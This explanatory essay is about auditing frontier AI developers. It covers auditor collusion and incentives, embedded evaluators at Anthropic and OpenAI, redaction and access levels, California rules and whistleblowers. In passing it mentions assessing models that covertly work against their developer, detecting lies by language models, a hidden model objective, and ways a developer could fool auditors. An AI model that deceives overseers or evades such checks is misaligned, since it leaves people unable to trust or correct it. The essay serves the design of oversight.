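A customer may hold the most useful evidence. The coalition showed the auditor a model from two-thirds of the way through training, while the developer sells the finished one. If the product's replies carry signed hashes of the model, a customer can show that the hash differs from the one in the audit report. The mismatch proves that the audit covered a different model, though not that the model being sold took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer would have to explain where that model came from.

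Employees can explain what the outside records mean. If 50 people know about the false declaration, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will report it that year. Threats or shared financial interests would lower that figure.

An employee may also know where the real records are. An independent laboratory could use the final saved model, the missing training data and the intermediate saved states to replay intervals from the undeclared third of the run. If the replayed intervals led to the model that customers use, the judge would no longer have to rely on the employee's word.

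## Who pays, chooses and admits the auditor

An auditor can side with a developer without any secret agreement. If the developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, the auditor may lose the client by writing a harsh report. To keep the client, it can ask for fewer records, accept a weak explanation or call a failed check minor, and every signature and hash will still verify.

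### When leniency pays

Suppose an auditor finds evidence that a developer understated its training compute. If the auditor keeps quiet, the developer renews its contract, which earns the auditor $4 million in profit, but there is a 10% chance that the truth comes out later and costs the auditor $30 million in other business. The expected loss is $3 million, so the auditor gains an average of $1 million by keeping quiet, even without a bribe.

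In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole modelled an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the job was easier than the worker claims. Reporting it would reduce the worker's pay, so the worker can bribe the supervisor to hide it. The owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for reporting, but the reward has to match the most the worker would pay for silence.

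To adapt this to the example, let D be the developer's loss if the evidence comes out, q the chance that it comes out despite the auditor's silence, and L the auditor's loss in that case. Let s be the auditor's reward for reporting. Hidden payments are also wasteful, since the developer may have to disguise them as consulting work that the auditor must then do, so only a share k of the bribe benefits the auditor. A bribe can pay when

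k(1 − q)D > s + qL.

The table uses D = $20 million, L = $30 million, k = ½ and no reward.

| Situation | Most that silence can be worth to the auditor | Auditor's expected loss | Does a deal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of exposure | $9 million | $3 million | Yes |
| 30% chance of exposure | $7 million | $9 million | No |
| 30% chance, plus the $4 million renewal | $11 million | $9 million | Yes |

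Catching bad auditors more often may therefore not be enough while the developer controls the renewal. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the regulator could instead offer a reward of more than $6 million for reporting, or more than $10 million if the renewal is also at stake.

Large rewards could tempt an auditor to invent violations. Tirole assumes that a supervisor can hide evidence but cannot fabricate it, which rules this out. A regulator could come close to meeting that assumption by paying only for transferable evidence, such as two contradictory signed records.

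### The Gujarat experiment

The best field evidence on these incentives comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Certain plants there had to choose and pay their own private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state's pollution control board.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the board on a two-year trial with 473 plants, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed the rules:

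- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, which the researchers call back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, suspiciously many readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced theirs the most. The legal limits had not changed, so plant owners probably made these cuts because they expected the board to act on reports it could believe.

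The trial shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced most of the parts together. Random assignment would probably do less for AI audits, where few organisations have the necessary skills. If one of three qualified auditors is lenient, a developer that can choose will pick that one, and a random draw would still select it a third of the time. An AI audit would also need something as definite to back-check as a pollution reading, such as a replayed training interval or a repeated test, rather than a general judgment that a model is well behaved.

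### Rewarding the first colluder to confess

A regulator can also give colluders a reason to distrust each other. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), Dong and colleagues designed contracts for a client that sends the same computation to two cloud companies and compares their answers. The companies could save money by agreeing on a made-up answer. The contracts work as follows:

1. Each company leaves a deposit. If the answers match, both get paid. If they differ, a trusted third party repeats the computation, and the cheat loses its deposit, part of which rewards the honest company.
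2. The companies can respond with a side contract, under which each leaves a second deposit and loses it by departing from the agreed false answer.
3. The client then offers a reward to the first company that reports the plot. That company still submits the false answer under the main contract, so it keeps its second deposit, and it gives the client the right answer under a separate contract.

Each company knows that the other could profit by reporting collusion, so neither has a good reason to collude. A company that falsely reports collusion has to pay for the repeated computation, which protects an honest partner.

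The same contracts could cover two auditors who replay the same training intervals. The argument assumes that the auditors care only about money, that the computation always gives the same answer, and that the third party can repeat it and takes no bribes. The client must also want the truth, so it would have to be a regulator, because the developer would be the one organizing the collusion.

The sums would be much larger than in the cloud case, where a cheat gains only the cost of the computation it skips. A developer with $20 million at stake could offer two auditors almost $10 million each, and the reward for confessing would have to exceed that. Few non-profit evaluators could leave a deposit large enough to fund that reward. In a small field, an auditor that betrayed a partner might also lose future work, which the contracts do not account for.

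### Anthropic's two evaluators

AI developers began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices in late 2026, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to do so in a September essay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as the first partner on September 18. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test models and their safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

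According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The central fund in Gujarat was a pooled source.

Accenture also has a business built around Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership nine months earlier in which the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. On the day of the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for an independent evaluator. AI companies should not own or govern it, it should have no other significant business with them, and its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, and a damaging report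 on Claude could hurt its own sales even without pressure from Anthropic.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit evaluator, avoids most of these problems. METR funds its work from donations. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that since October, six METR employees have had Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can dispute these redactions in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

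Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can too, but they receive less information. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. If a company can block a report, readers who see no report cannot tell whether the review is unfinished or the company blocked its publication.

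Critics have also questioned METR's independence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It does accept access and tokens (free use of models), according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. That gives developers some influence, since METR needs access to do this work and a developer that disliked a report could refuse it next time. The Hugging Face investigators admitted that a similar worry had affected some of their drafting.

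METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. This shows that criticism need not end the relationship, though one case can't rule out quieter forms of influence.

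### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that his company would also give evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice.
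- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and separately test its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models late in training.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months and write two reports. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable. An outsider would struggle to enforce that distinction, because an unfavourable training record usually also contains trade secrets. A developer could truthfully cite those secrets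 even if it was withholding the record mainly because it was unfavourable.

Under the publication rules quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal company attestation or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions.

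The table compares the three arrangements with the most public detail.

| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Anthropic pays | METR's donors | Not reported |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's in the announcement; more limited than METR's in October | About that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods |
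| Contact with staff | Direct in principle; details unsettled | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others |
| Redaction | Not settled | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Right to publish | More limited than METR's | Yes, without approval | Yes, after redaction |

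The other agreements with OpenAI also vary. Within its chosen training run, METR sets its own priorities and can sample saved models, transcripts and monitoring records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this is less than METR had proposed in October. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that might later sell itself to the developer could have a reason to stay on good terms with it, whatever the fee.

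### The dispute over staff and Slack

The main complaint about OpenAI's programme is that it falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

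Who chooses the interviewees matters a great deal if few people know about a problem. Suppose 5 employees out of 50 know that a safety test failed, and the assessors can interview 10. If the assessors pick the 10 at random, they will miss all 5 about 31% of the time, whereas a developer that picks the 10 can leave out all 5 deliberately. Access to Slack messages would also help, since assessors could search them without knowing whom to ask.

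OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. These replies do not contradict the critics, because an assessor can have deep access to one training run and still have little chance of learning about another.

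Mother Jones goes further, arguing that an assessment cannot be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, a conflict of interest that the article discloses. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners, but agrees that the programme does not meet the September commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a White House agreement and did not mention Altman's pledge.

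The dismissal of three OpenAI safety employees in October added to the doubts. All three later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote in November that embedded auditing works only if auditors actually get employee-level access. Boise State Public Radio's report includes OpenAI's defence of the programme but no explanation from the company for the dismissals, so it doesn't establish any link between them and the evaluators. Whatever the reason, an outside team that loses its contact loses someone who knew which records existed.

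### What readers lose to redaction

An auditor can learn much more than it may publish, as METR's report of November 5 shows. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It interviewed staff and saw data on training, computation and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

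Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, but METR was free to publish its overall conclusion. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so the public must trust METR's judgment more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from competitors, but a weaker one for keeping them from a regulator or a second auditor, who could check METR's reasoning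 under the same duty of confidentiality.

A reader who suspects bias in this case also cannot easily tell which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress may please investors as much as it alarms regulators.

McCandlish says that this study was separate from the embedded programme, so it does not show how the narrower redaction rules in METR's October agreement will work. Heavy redaction is not inevitable, though. METR published a pilot study in May with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no company removed anything important to the report's conclusions from that study, except where the text notes it.

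### How much access an audit needs

Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels that help classify these arrangements. They recommend level 1, at which auditors rely mostly on the company's statements, as a baseline for all frontier developers. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is level 2, at which auditors also see samples of the underlying records.

METR's autumn work at Anthropic had several features of level 2, since it covered unreleased models, compute data and staff interviews. Apollo's access at OpenAI includes some of the same kinds of record, but only for four specific claims. Level 2 is meant to assess risks across the whole company, so a deep study of one question may not meet it. Neither arrangement approaches level 3, because nothing public suggests that the auditors receive cryptographic evidence that the records are complete or original.

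The level describes how much an auditor can learn, but offers limited protection against a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore add safeguards for independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people who moved between auditing and the industry would have to wait before taking certain roles. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. A non-profit overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, as the US accounting oversight board can for financial auditors. Full reports would go to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, which would address much of the problem with METR's November report.

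Goyal and colleagues tested what an auditor gains from more access to a model, compared with more questions or more computing power. In each experiment, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied the probe's size, the number of questions it could ask and how much of the audited model it could see, from answers only, through numerical scores, to the internal values of successive layers.

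| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and more computing power |
| Detecting whether the developer reported the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal values, especially from early layers |
| Detecting lies by a language model | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Seeing one internal layer; more questions and computing power helped modestly |

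An auditor can sometimes substitute one resource for another. A fairness auditor that cannot see inside a model may do nearly as well by asking it more questions, so the auditor and developer can negotiate over which to provide. More questions are a poor substitute for internal access in the second task, which is the closest to collusion because the developer is feeding the auditor false answers.

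More access did not always help, even in detecting lies. When the probes were tested on kinds of lie absent from their training, access to extra layers sometimes made no difference or made detection worse, while more computing power still helped. However, the paper also cites an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send it questions did not.

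These results are a poor guide to exact quantities. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, and the researchers knew the right answers, which a real auditor would not. A better-designed probe might also do more with the same resources. The internal values came from real models, but a determined developer could try to fabricate those too, and an auditor would need commitments or re-execution to detect it.

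### What the rules require

California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A large developer must describe in its published safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that their involvement was minimal.

Two other California bills deal with auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence against some injury claims. The attorney general could withdraw approval from an organisation that lost its independence. That power would matter because a certificate that limits lawsuits gives developers a strong reason to seek a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state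 agency before carrying out certain audits and let members of the public report their misconduct. Neither bill was law at the end of 2025.

The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, covers more companies but is voluntary. OpenAI describes it as a commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls. A signatory that chose a weak assessor would face no legal penalty under the accord. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal bills would require audits of frontier developers if Congress passed them.

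Neither SB 53 nor the accord gives auditors a legal right to see raw compute records or evaluation logs, or requires developers to keep them for audit. An auditor's access therefore depends on a contract with the developer. A law could instead require developers to show specified records to any accredited auditor that the regulator assigns. If the regulator also collected the fees, the developer would no longer choose or pay its auditor, or decide whether to admit it.

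### Employees who can break a coalition

A coalition also has to keep its own employees quiet. In the earlier example with 50 insiders, if legal protection raised each person's yearly chance of reporting from 2% to 5%, the chance that at least one would report that year would rise from 64% to 92%. The coalition could respond by telling fewer people. With ten insiders, the chance would fall to 40%, but ten people may not be enough to carry out a large secret training run.

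Rewards make insiders' silence more expensive to buy. If a regulator pays $1 million for proof of a false declaration, the coalition may have to offer each insider at least that much, because any one of them can expose it. For 50 insiders, the total would be at least $50 million, more than the $20 million the developer stood to lose in the bribery example. US securities law already rewards whistleblowers with 10–30% of the money collected in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. As with auditors, requiring documents or other evidence for a reward would give employees less reason to make false accusations.

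SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but it does not reward them for reporting. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports.

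An engineer who runs the job scheduler could be the first to notice an unlogged run, but may fall outside this protection. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but does not mention embedded assessors. An OpenAI employee who told Apollo about a hidden test might therefore lack protection. If that employee was not on the approved list, Apollo would also have to involve the company before discussing the test. Lawmakers could protect reports to accredited auditors, and contracts could let employees speak to those auditors in confidence.
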